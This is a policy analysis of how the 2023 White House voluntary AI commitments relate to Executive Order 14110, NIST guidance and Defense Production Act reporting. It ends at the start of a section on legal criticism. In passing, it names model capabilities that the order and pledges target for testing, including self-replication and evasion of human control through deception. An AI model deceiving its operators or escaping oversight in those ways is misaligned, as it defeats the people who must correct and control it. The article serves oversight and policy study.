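# How the 2023 White House AI commitments fed into Executive Order 14110 and NIST guidance

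## What did the companies promise in July 2023, and what was the order of October 2023?

On July 21, 2023, seven American AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about how they would test, protect and label their most powerful systems. Eight more companies joined them on September 12. The commitments have no legal force. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Among other things, he told the Commerce Department to require some AI developers to report to the government, and he told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write several pieces of guidance. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

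The pledges and the order share several subjects, and the White House was already working on the order when it announced the pledges. Whether the order turned the pledges into law depends on the wording of both texts and on what a President can make a private company do without a new act of Congress.

### The eight pledges

The companies that signed in July were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The administration brokered the deal, according to *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report published by PBS. In September the White House announced a second group: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Its summary of their pledges repeats the July summary almost word for word.

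The full July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups the pledges under safety, security and trust. The companies promised to do the following.

Safety:

1. Put models or systems through red-teaming (structured testing in which people try to make a system fail or do harm, to find its flaws), with both insiders and outsiders looking for misuse, societal risks and national security dangers.
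2. Work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous new capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

Security:

3. Invest in defenses against hackers and disloyal insiders, to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers inside a trained model that determine its outputs and that let whoever holds them run it.
4. Give outsiders a reason to find and report weaknesses, for instance through bounties, contests or prizes.

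Trust:

5. Build ways for users to tell whether audio or visual content came from an AI system, using provenance (a record of where content came from and how it changed), watermarking (a hard-to-remove signal in the content itself), or both.
6. Publish reports on what their systems can do, where they fall short and which uses are appropriate, including the effects on fairness and bias.
7. Give priority to research on the societal risks of AI, including discrimination and threats to privacy.
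8. Develop and deploy advanced AI to help with society's greatest challenges, such as climate change and the early detection of cancer.

The pledges vary a good deal in how much they require. The red-teaming pledge lists what testers should examine: help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the use of tools, including control of physical systems; a model's capacity to copy itself; and societal harms such as bias. The pledge on model weights commits companies to limiting access to staff whose jobs require it and running a program to detect insider threats. An outsider with enough access could check whether a company had done these things. A violation of the eighth pledge would be much harder to identify, since almost any AI company can point to a project on health or climate.

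Under the full White House text, pledges that mention particular models apply only to generative models (those that produce text, images and the like) that are more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. So on the day the companies signed, the red-teaming pledge covered no model that the public could already use. The text doesn't define how to measure "more powerful" or name anyone to decide which models qualify. The White House fact sheet, preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), omits this limit and describes the companies as testing "their AI systems before their release", which sounds like all of their systems.

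### The clauses that point towards law

*Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a note published the same month by the law firm Jones Day, describes the commitments as "non-binding". The text of the commitments contains no penalty and appoints no one to check on the companies, but two passages refer to firmer measures to come.

In the preface to the commitments, the White House calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and says that new laws, rules, oversight and enforcement will have to follow. In September, it called them an "important bridge to government action".

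The other comes just before the list of pledges and concerns the companies, which intend the commitments to stay in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This is the closest thing in the document to an expiry date, and if no such regulation arrives, the pledges continue. The wording is loose. "Intend" is weaker than "promise", nobody has the job of deciding when a regulation covers "substantially the same issues", and the clause leaves open whether a rule on, say, testing alone would end only the testing pledge or all eight.

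The preface is better evidence of a plan to regulate than the companies' clause, because it states what the administration wanted. The clause shows that the companies expected regulation on these subjects and were willing to say so in public, but it doesn't commit them to supporting any particular rule. Neither passage settles what the rules would contain, because a government can call a pledge a first step and then write rules that depart from it.

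### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the President. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress, explains that the Constitution doesn't mention such orders and no statute grants a general power to issue them, though Presidents are widely accepted to have that power. An order has legal effect only if it rests on the President's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated.

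The standard illustration is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court case. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the nation's steel mills to keep them running through a threatened strike. The steel companies sued and won, because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized the seizure. Courts now mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which held that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when the President acts against the will of Congress.

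Biden could tell the departments under him to write reports, draft guidance and hold consultations on AI, within the law and their budgets. But he needed a statute to order a company to do something, even if the company had already promised to do it. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order's text in the Federal Register, therefore cites the Defense Production Act to require information from AI developers. It relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a statute for use in declared national emergencies, to make cloud providers report foreign customers who train large models.

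Biden's authority was limited even within the government. The order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulatory agencies, so in the section on critical infrastructure he only "encouraged" them to consider making safety guidance mandatory. Under the closing provisions, private parties cannot enforce the order against the government in court.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* explains that a valid order has the force of law until a court, Congress or a President voids or revokes it. It cites a 1993 order by President Clinton, which President George W. Bush revoked in 2001 before President Obama reversed the policy again in 2009. A later President could likewise revoke anything Biden established by executive order alone.

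### NIST, BIS and the Defense Production Act

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, writes technical guidance that it cannot require companies to follow. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying and managing the risks of AI systems. *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), a notice from the privacy group EPIC, points out that the framework came six months before the pledges. The companies' second pledge names the framework as an example of a shared standard.

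The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in the Commerce Department, is best known for controlling exports of sensitive technology. It also surveys American industries and had the power to demand information, a power the government would use for AI. An example of its more usual work is a survey, with the Department of War, of about 500 manufacturers on what is holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) in the defense industry. Newsroom America files its item on the survey under the Defense Production Act.

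Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. In *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, Neenan and Nicastro (2023) describe it as a broad set of powers to influence domestic industry for national defense. The most direct of these lets the President require companies to put certain contracts ahead of others. The power that matters for AI, in Title VII, lets the President obtain information from businesses, which Levin (2025) described in testimony to a House committee as "information on the industrial base".

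Most of the DPA expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) reports that it lapsed for a time in October and November 2025, and its February 2026 update puts the next expiry at September 30, 2026. A stopgap bill text from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would move that to December 11, and GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that a stopgap funding law running to the same day took effect in early September. A reporting duty that rests on the DPA is therefore vulnerable to a lapse in the act as well as to a change of President.

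### The parts of the order that matter here

The order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. It opens with eight guiding principles, which differ from the companies' eight pledges and include support for workers, fair competition and the government's own use of AI. Five sections of the order relate to the pledges, while long parts cover other matters, such as visas for AI specialists.

The key definition in Section 3 is of a "dual-use foundation model", Biden's term for the models that worried him most. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and works across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating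 powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model still meets the definition if its developer adds safeguards to prevent users from misusing it.

In section 4.1 of the order, Biden gave NIST 270 days to produce guidance, including a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI, a companion to an existing framework for writing secure software, and guidelines for red-teaming, especially of dual-use foundation models. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm, for example in biology and cybersecurity. All of this was advice to developers, since NIST is not a regulator.

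Section 4.2 is the binding part of the order. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies developing dual-use foundation models, or showing an intent to develop them, to report to the government on an ongoing basis. The companies would have to describe their training plans, say who owned and held the model weights, explain how they protected the weights, and hand over the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters would have to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. Until the Secretary set technical conditions, the model reporting rules generally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic).

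Section 4.5 covers synthetic content, meaning material that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. It gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing tools for tracking where content comes from, labeling it and detecting fakes. Guidance on those tools was due within another 180 days. The White House budget office would then tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own official content.

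Section 4.6 covers models whose weights are widely available, for instance because the developer has posted them online. Biden acknowledged substantial benefits for innovation and substantial security risks, since people with the weights may be able to remove a model's safeguards. He asked the Commerce Department to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations within 270 days, but he imposed no restrictions.

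### Timeline, May 2023 to January 2025

The 2024 entries are deadlines, counted from the day Biden signed the order, and not dates on which anyone delivered.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris meet the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. A further meeting, on cybersecurity, follows at the companies' request. |
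| June 2023 | Biden meets AI experts and researchers in San Francisco. |
| July 2023 | Harris meets consumer protection, labor and civil rights leaders to discuss the risks of AI. |
| July 21, 2023 | Seven companies make the eight pledges. The White House says that it is developing an executive order. |
| August 2023 | The administration launches a two-year competition to use AI to protect important software. |
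| September 12, 2023 | Eight more companies join. |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110. |
| November 1, 2023 | The order appears in the Federal Register. |
| January 28, 2024 | Deadline for the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from developers and owners of large computing clusters (section 4.2). |
| June 26, 2024 | Deadline for the Commerce Department's report on synthetic content (section 4.5). |
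| July 26, 2024 | Deadline for NIST's guidance (section 4.1) and for the report on widely available weights (section 4.6). |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes the order. |

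## Which pledges reappear in the order, and in what words?

Of the companies' July commitments, the red-teaming pledge reappears in the order most nearly intact. Four of the five subjects that companies promised to test for appear in the order, in the same sequence. Most of the other pledges reappear as something different, often a job for a government department, and the pledge to reward outsiders for finding flaws doesn't reappear. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), a news report from the day Biden signed the order, uses the word "codifies" for what the order does to the commitments, but codifying a promise normally means writing it into law more or less intact, which doesn't describe most of these pledges.

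*President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the White House fact sheet, describes the order only as building on earlier actions, "including work that led to voluntary commitments from 15 leading companies". The order could build on that work without repeating any of the commitments' wording.

### The eight pledges set against the order

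The companies signed two slightly different texts. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the version for the September group, changes which models are covered and adds some qualifications. For instance, any forum for sharing information has to respect privacy law and contracts, and testers need to examine a subject only where it is relevant to what the model can do and how people will use it. The five testing subjects and the passages on weights, bounties, content marking, public reports and research are the same in both texts. The comparison with the order is the same for either version.

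In the table, "close" means the order covers most of a pledge's subjects in similar terms. "Partial" means it covers only some of them, or gives the work to someone other than the companies. The ratings concern subject and wording, so a close match can still involve a different task.

| Pledge | Matching section of the order | Who must act | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team models, with insiders and outsiders | 4.2(a)(i)(C); also 4.1(a)(ii) | Developers of dual-use foundation models report results to the government; NIST writes testing guidance | Close |
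| 2. Share information on risks with other companies and governments | 4.2(a)(i) | The same developers, reporting to the government only | Partial |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | 4.2(a)(i)(B); also 4.2(a)(i)(A) | The same developers report what protection they have | Partial |
| 4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | None | Nobody | Absent |
| 5. Mark AI-generated audio and visual content | 4.5; also 10.1(b)(viii)(C) | The Commerce Department and the White House budget office | Partial |
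| 6. Publish reports on capabilities, limits and appropriate uses | 4.2(a)(i)(C), for test results only | Developers of dual-use foundation models, reporting to the government | Partial |
| 7. Give priority to research on societal risks | 7; 9; 10.1(b)(iv) | The Justice Department, the National Science Foundation, NIST and other agencies | Partial |
| 8. Use advanced AI on society's greatest challenges | 5.2(e) to (h); also 6(c) | The Energy Department, the health department and other agencies | Partial |

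The order gives companies duties in four of the eight rows, all from subsection 4.2(a)(i). In the rows on content marking, societal risks and great challenges, it assigns the work to the government. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, AGORA's archived copy of the order, includes an editors' note consistent with this pattern, which classifies the order as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

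Only half of the information-sharing pledge reappears in the order. Companies had promised to set up or join a forum where they could agree on safety practices and share news of attempts to get around safeguards. The order requires developers to report to the government, but they have no duty to tell competitors anything, and attempts to get around safeguards are not among the things they must report. The nearest thing to a forum is the AI Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee with members from companies, universities and government, but Biden asked it for advice on the narrower subject of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

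### The red-teaming lists, subject by subject

Developers were to report how their models had performed in tests based on NIST's red-teaming guidelines. Until NIST had written those guidelines, developers had to report the kinds of test result that Biden listed in section 4.2(a)(i)(C) of the order. This interim list is the passage that most resembles the companies' pledge.

| Subject | The red-teaming pledge | The interim list in the order |
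|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as making weapons easier to develop, design, acquire or use | Making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons |
| Cyber | Helping people to discover vulnerabilities, exploit them or put them to operational use | Discovering software vulnerabilities and developing exploits (ways of attacking through them) |
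| Tools | "System interaction and tool use", including the capacity to control physical systems | Using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events" |
| Self-copying | The capacity of models to copy themselves or "self-replicate" | "Self-replication or propagation" |
| Societal harm | Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination | Nothing |

After self-replication, the interim list ends with "associated measures to meet safety objectives", which refers to what a company has done about a danger.

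The shared sequence is less striking for biological weapons and cyberattacks, which are familiar worries. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model also puts weapons first and cyber operations second. Tool use and self-replication are a less obvious pair, but they come next in both lists and in the same order. Direct copying, a common source or common drafters could explain the resemblance equally well.

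The wording on weapons changed the most. The interim list omitted chemical and radiological weapons and added the phrase "non-state actors." As a result, it didn't call for the results of any test of whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent or speed up a hostile government's biological weapons program.

The order's interim list of test results to report doesn't fully match its definition of a dual-use foundation model. The definition gives the example of a model that helps "non-experts" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is broader than the pledge because it adds nuclear weapons. A model might therefore fall under the order because of its chemistry capabilities, and its developer would have to report training plans and the protection of the weights, but the interim list wouldn't cover the chemical weapons tests. The interim list also refers to non-state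 actors rather than non-experts, and a non-state actor can have expertise, as a terrorist group with trained biologists would.

Only biological weapons and cyber capabilities appear in both the order's definition and the interim list. The definition also gives escape from human control as an example of a dangerous capability, which the interim list omits. The interim list includes tool use and self-replication, which are not among the definition's examples. On these subjects, the interim list is closer to the companies' pledge than to the order's definition.

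Other parts of the order cover the weapons missing from the interim list. The Energy Department had to develop tools for testing whether AI systems could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, among others. The Department of Homeland Security had to assess how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, consulting private AI laboratories and outside evaluators as appropriate. Section 4.4, which sets out the assessment, calls for "a particular focus on biological weapons", so the narrow wording of the interim list may reflect a priority more than an oversight. Either way, officials could study chemical and nuclear risks with the companies' help, but the interim list did not entitle them to test results on those risks.

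The other changes are smaller. The order omits the pledge's reminder that cyber capabilities can be useful for defense and "might be appropriate to include in a system". That reminder protected companies that wanted to keep such capabilities in their products, and it was less necessary in the order because a duty to report test results doesn't stop companies from keeping them. The wording on tools became somewhat broader, since "virtual events" would seem to cover actions that don't involve a physical machine, such as moving money between accounts. Biden also added "propagation" to self-replication without defining either term.

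### Where bias went

Bias and discrimination are the only testing subject dropped entirely from the list. Red-teaming as defined in section 3(d) still covers them, since "harmful or discriminatory outputs" is the first example given of the flaws that red teams look for. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* points out how broad this definition is. In computer security, red-teaming usually means imitating an attacker, but the order uses the term for structured testing for many kinds of flaws, often but not necessarily with an attacker's methods.

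The breadth matters because the interim list was temporary. If NIST included tests for discrimination in its guidelines, the results could become reportable under the main rule. The order allowed NIST to include these tests but didn't direct it to.

Biden's order dealt with bias mostly by addressing the people who use AI. It called for guidance to federal agencies setting minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety, including checks for discrimination where appropriate. It also required the Labor Department to publish guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring, and the housing department to publish guidance on tenant screening.

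Under the pledge, developers would check a model for bias before releasing it, while these parts of the order cover the agencies, employers and landlords that use AI systems. There is a good case for the second approach, since whether a screening tool discriminates depends heavily on the data and rules a landlord gives it. But bias in the underlying model can affect thousands of products, and its developer is in the best position to find and fix it. The two approaches would have complemented each other, though the order's duties on companies include only the second.

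### Same subject, different task

Even on red-teaming, where the pledge and the order match closely, the task changed. The companies promised to run tests, whereas the interim rule required developers to provide the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted", so a developer that had run no such tests had no results to provide. The White House fact sheet refers to sharing the results of "all red-team safety tests", which is also broader than the four subjects on the interim list.

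Three other pledges changed more plainly.

The pledge to protect model weights became a requirement to report on how they are protected. The companies had promised to limit access to unreleased weights, watch for insider threats, and store the weights in a secure environment. Section 4.2(a)(i)(B) of the order requires companies only to describe their safeguards and sets no minimum standard. A company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately, although it would then have to explain the weaknesses to officials.

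The reporting duty was broader than the pledge in some ways. It covered the weights of any dual-use foundation model, whereas the pledge covers only unreleased weights. It also required developers to describe how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats". The pledge on weights is about theft and leaks, but someone may also do harm by tampering with a model during training.

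Research on the pledges suggests what a government report could add. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score whether companies' own public disclosures through the end of 2024 showed that they had kept the pledges. They scored the original fifteen signatories and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The average score was 53% across all the pledges but 17% on the security of model weights, where eleven of the 16 companies scored zero.

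The low scores show that the public can't tell whether most companies kept this promise. The eleven companies that scored zero may still have guarded their weights. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company may have good security reasons for saying little about its defenses, and some signatories hardly develop models at all. Reporting to the government partly makes up for the lack of public information, because officials can learn details that would be dangerous to publish. The order dropped the pledge's specific safeguards, but it gave the government a way to check on companies, which the pledge had not.

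**The pledge to publish test results became a requirement to report them to the government.** The companies promised to publish reports for all significant new releases of the models the pledges cover. These reports were to include safety evaluations, as far as companies could responsibly disclose them, and the results of the adversarial tests used to judge whether a model was fit to deploy. Section 4.2 of the order requires companies to give their test results to the federal government but doesn't require either party to publish them.

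The public reports that companies pledged and the reports that the order requires serve different readers. A hospital deciding whether to buy a system needs to know where it performs badly, while a biosecurity official wants to know whether it can help someone grow a pathogen. The companies pledged to publish reports on models they release publicly, but the order requires them to report to the government from the time they plan to train a model onward. A company that trained a dangerous model but never released it would still have to report it, even though its pledge to publish wouldn't apply.

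**The order made content marking a subject for agencies to study.** The companies had agreed to build watermarking or provenance systems and to supply tools for checking whether their own products had made a particular image or recording. Section 4.5 gave the work to the government instead, and the order did not require any company to mark its content. In the fact sheet, the White House hoped that agencies labeling their own material would "set an example for the private sector".

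### Pledges without a close counterpart

The pledge to offer bounties for finding flaws in AI is the only one with no counterpart in the order. The order does include prizes and competitions for other purposes, such as bonus prizes for organizations that support small businesses and technology contests on healthcare for veterans, and it refers to a joint prize challenge with the United Kingdom on privacy tools. It also contains pilot projects for finding flaws, but in these, agencies would use AI to look for flaws in government software.

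The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the order's broad definition of red-teaming arguably covers bounties, but warns against treating different kinds of testing as interchangeable. A red team generally works with the developer's cooperation, while a bounty program gives anyone who finds a problem a reason to report it, including people the company would never have thought to hire. The Center describes discussion of independent, external research as "glaringly missing" from the order.

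Neither the pledge nor the order settles whether the law protects people who test chatbots for harmful answers. American law gives some protection to people who probe software for security flaws in good faith, but it isn't clear that this covers someone who coaxes a chatbot into discriminatory or abusive answers, since that may not count as security research. A bounty program can set out what its own participants are allowed to do, but researchers outside such programs would have to rely on the law. The Center urged agencies to clarify whether the protections apply and to extend them where they fell short.

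Outside testing appears in the order's section on the government's own use of AI. The White House budget office was to give agencies recommendations on external testing of AI and on independent evaluation of vendors' claims about their products. Those recommendations could have influenced companies that sell to the government, but they are quite different from the July promise, in which the AI companies said they would bring in independent experts themselves.

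The order covers only one part of the pledge to publish model reports, the test results. Section 4.2 does not require companies to tell users what a model can do, where it fails or which uses are inappropriate. The order's public reporting requirements apply to federal agencies, which were to publish lists of how they used AI.

The companies had promised to prioritize research on societal risks and to strengthen their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse and harm on a company's products. The related passages of the order assign work to the government and give companies no research tasks. They required the National Science Foundation to fund a network for research on privacy technology, NIST to advise agencies on one mathematical method of protecting personal data, and the Attorney General to report on AI in criminal justice. The pledge also mentioned protecting children,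 a subject covered in section 4.5, which required the Commerce Department to look at ways of preventing AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material.

Wang and colleagues count 13 of the 30 indicators under bounties, public reports and societal-risk research. Public reporting has seven, more than any other pledge. The number of indicators reflects how many separate actions are in each pledge, not their importance, but it gives a rough idea of how much of the pledges' text had no close equivalent among the companies' legal duties.

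The pledge on society's greatest challenges fared better, since the government had its own programs to offer. The order directs the Energy Department to support AI tools against climate change and calls for a report on AI in research on "major societal and global challenges", a phrase close to the companies' own. The companies had also promised to support training for students and workers, and the order directs departments to do similar work, including a pilot program meant to train 500 new researchers by 2025. Cancer detection, a standard example in the pledges, does not appear in the order.

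### What Biden added

The interim list and the weight-protection clause cover measures that the companies had already accepted in some form. Other duties in section 4.2 do not come from the pledges.

The order's duty to report large computing clusters has no counterpart in the pledges, which cover only models and the systems built on them. The duty applies to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", so a cluster owner that has never trained a model would also have to report.

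Another is the planned requirement that cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, report foreign customers who train large models that could be useful in cyberattacks. Each report would at least identify the customer and disclose the training run. Providers would also have to make their foreign resellers pass on the same information, so that customers couldn't avoid being reported by using a middleman. Other proposed rules would require the resellers to verify their customers' names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses.

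Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which signed the July pledges, also run large cloud businesses. They had promised to be careful with their own models, and rules of this kind would also require them, as cloud providers, to monitor what other people were training.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation, which the companies hadn't specifically promised to examine. The closest capability in the pledges is self-replication, but a model could copy itself openly or deceive its operators without making copies. Biden left deception off the order's interim list, so developers didn't have to hand over results on it until NIST's guidance called for them.

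Biden also addressed biological weapons with a measure that isn't in the pledges. Section 4.4 is meant to get suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material to screen customers' orders for dangerous sequences. Agencies that fund life-science research would require recipients to buy from suppliers that follow the screening framework. Under the pledge, AI companies test whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. Screening doesn't depend on that testing, and it may stop the person from obtaining the material even if a model does help.

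### The order's one mention of the commitments

The companies' commitments appear once in the order, in section 11(a)(ii), which is about foreign policy. Biden directed the Secretary of State, working with White House officials and other agencies, to lead efforts towards an international framework for managing AI risks. Those efforts were to include encouraging allies to support "voluntary commitments similar to those that United States companies have made". The passage gives no title or date for the commitments and doesn't name any company.

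The word "voluntary" occurs in only two other places. Section 4.6 uses it for one possible way of managing models with widely available weights, and section 8 uses it in describing patient safety organizations. Section 2(d) names the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (a White House statement of principles), NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and an earlier executive order on racial equity as earlier steps to build on. That passage is about civil rights, so the absence of the companies' commitments there is not very surprising. Their absence from section 4.2 is more surprising, because that section repeats the wording of the red-teaming pledge.

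Section 11 also makes it hard to read the order as a replacement for the pledges. Biden was recommending them to other countries as a model while imposing legal duties at home on some of the same subjects. The order also has nothing on bounties and no duty to publish, so it would be a weak candidate for the regulation that the companies expected to end their commitments. Apple signed in July 2024, almost nine months after the order, which suggests that the company and the White House both still considered the pledges to be in effect.

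## How did a promise to test become a legal duty to report?

The companies promised to test their models, but section 4.2 of the order requires them to report information. This change is largely due to the law Biden relied on, the Defense Production Act (DPA). The DPA lets officials demand information, so they could ask a company whether it had tested if a model could help someone develop biological weapons, and what it had found. It is much less clear that they could make the company run the test.

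### The power to demand information

The power comes from section 705 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. § 4555), which lets the President obtain information from "any person", require reports, make people keep records, inspect their documents and premises, and take sworn testimony. The President may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", which can include a simple questionnaire. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power extends to studies of how well American industry could support national defense. BIS's industrial surveys are studies of this kind.

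The phrase "any person" covers far more than defense contractors. It also applies whether or not a company signed the pledges, so a developer that had refused to sign in 2023 could legally be asked the same questions as OpenAI or Google.

The duty reached a company in stages:

1. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require the reports. Because he addressed section 4.2 to the Secretary, no company had to report anything until the Commerce Department acted.
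2. The department had to define the scope and purpose of its inquiry and make sure that no other agency already had adequate data. Section 705 calls for regulations to guarantee both.
3. BIS could then put its questions to companies, which had to answer.
4. If a company defied a subpoena, the government could ask a federal district court to order it to comply, and the court could punish further refusal as contempt. Section 706 separately allows the government to seek an injunction against anyone who has violated the DPA or is about to.

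Anyone who willfully fails to do what section 705 requires also faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Congress last raised the fine in 1992, from $1,000. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford to train a leading AI model, so prison or a finding of contempt would be a more serious threat.

Companies get some protection in return. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose what it told them unless the President determines that secrecy would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalties as a company that willfully refuses to answer. This protection makes it easier for a developer to be candid about weaknesses in its defenses, but it also makes section 705 a poor way to inform the public.

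### The three kinds of information

Section 4.2(a)(i), in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), sets out what developers of dual-use foundation models had to report.

The first kind, about current and planned training, resembles an ordinary industrial survey, in which the government asks who makes what and how easily someone could disrupt production.

The second kind is about model weights. The order requires companies to report both "ownership and possession", which can differ. A small developer might own its weights while a larger company stores them on its servers, and a thief could then steal them from either company. A government that knew only the owner's name might examine the wrong company's security.

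The third kind is the results of red-team tests and any steps the company has taken to improve those results. A company can describe its plans and security arrangements from its own records, but it can report test results only if somebody has run a test.

### Did the order require tests?

Until NIST published its testing guidelines, developers had to report results only from tests they had run. The permanent rule is harder to interpret. It requires developers to report the results of "any developed dual-use foundation model's performance" in relevant red-team testing based on NIST's guidelines.

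The permanent rule can arguably be read as a duty to test. It covers any developed model, and a company can't supply a model's results on a test that nobody ran. Biden also limited the interim rule, in the next sentence, to testing "that the company has conducted", but left that phrase out of the permanent rule. He may therefore not have meant to limit the permanent rule to completed tests.

There is a stronger case that the order required only disclosure. Both rules come under an instruction to provide "information, reports, or records". Section 4.1 describes NIST's guidelines as a way to enable developers to conduct tests, which suggests help rather than a requirement. Section 705 matters most, because it allows the President only to gather information. A court choosing between the two readings would have good reason to prefer this one, since it keeps Biden within his authority under the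 statute.

The power to require reports can oblige a company to produce a document that doesn't exist yet, such as a count of its machines, but that count describes what the company already has. An order to run an experiment would go well beyond that, although officials could have argued that running a test is only a more expensive way of completing the report.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special advisor on AI, described the duty in stronger terms in a June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). He said that the order used the DPA to make sure companies were "actually doing the safety tests", and that it compelled them to give the government much more detailed information about testing than they had pledged to publish, and to do so before releasing their systems. Section 4.2 requires information "on an ongoing basis" but sets no deadline linked to release.

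Buchanan knew how the administration meant to use the power, so his account deserves some weight, but it describes pressure better than it describes legal obligation. He said the new AI Safety Institute would publish guidance on testing, and officials would then base their questions to companies on it. He expected companies to change their procedures as a result. A developer has a good reason to run a particular test if it knows that officials will ask about it and that lying or staying silent would risk prosecution. But the developer could still answer that it hadn't run the test, and section 4.2 gave officials no power to delay the model's release. Buchanan also said that the order didn't limit what companies could develop.

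Buchanan also said that the administration couldn't require companies to make their AI systems more secure. He said that the government had no authority to make them publicly disclose the sources of their training material, and that the extent of its powers was ultimately a question for Congress. The public therefore still depended on the companies' pledge to publish reports, and Buchanan pointed to the lengthy ones that had accompanied Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude.

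### What confidential reports could have shown

Many companies had published much less than that. Wang and colleagues scored the 16 signatories on their public disclosures and didn't count news stories or leaks. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the pledges was a main cause of the disagreements.

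OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the study's cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September. The table compares the order's questions with what the 16 companies had made public by the end of 2024.

| Subject of the order's questions | Public evidence from the 16 companies |
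|---|---|
| Training plans and the security of training | Not scored, because the pledges don't cover them |
| Protection of model weights | 5 had documented at least one of three measures |
| Red-team tests | 7 had documented internal tests and 8 external tests; 2 had covered every subject in the pledge |
| Results of those tests | 5 had published results of the tests used to judge whether a model was fit to release |

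The three measures for weights were cybersecurity practices, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each documented two of these measures, and Amazon and Google had each documented one. Anthropic was the only company whose public documents pointed to an insider threat program for its weights.

The paper gives two averages for the weight security pledge, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. They differ because of Palantir, which the text lists among the eleven companies that scored zero but a table credits with full marks. The lower figure fits the paper's statement that no company received full marks. With either average, the pledge ranks last of the eight, well below the next lowest, reporting of flaws by outsiders, which averaged 34%.

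Confidential reports could have shown officials which of the zeros meant poor security and which meant only silence.

Reports on testing could have been just as useful. Amazon had said publicly that it red-teamed its models in several rounds, but Wang and colleagues found no results from those tests and no evidence that the company had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. The order's interim list includes both subjects, so if Amazon had developed a covered model, it would have had to hand over its results on them or reveal that it had none.

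The reports would have filled only some of the gaps, however. The order covers developers of dual-use foundation models, and several of the 16 companies mostly build products on other people's models. Even a long confidential report to BIS would not have raised a company's score, because the scoring relied on public information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had publicly announced agreements giving the AI Safety Institute access to their models.

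### Did Biden stretch the Defense Production Act?

Critics argued that Biden was using a law about industrial supplies to regulate software. Mehra (2025) makes a detailed legal case for this view in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Some of her premises are much stronger than others.

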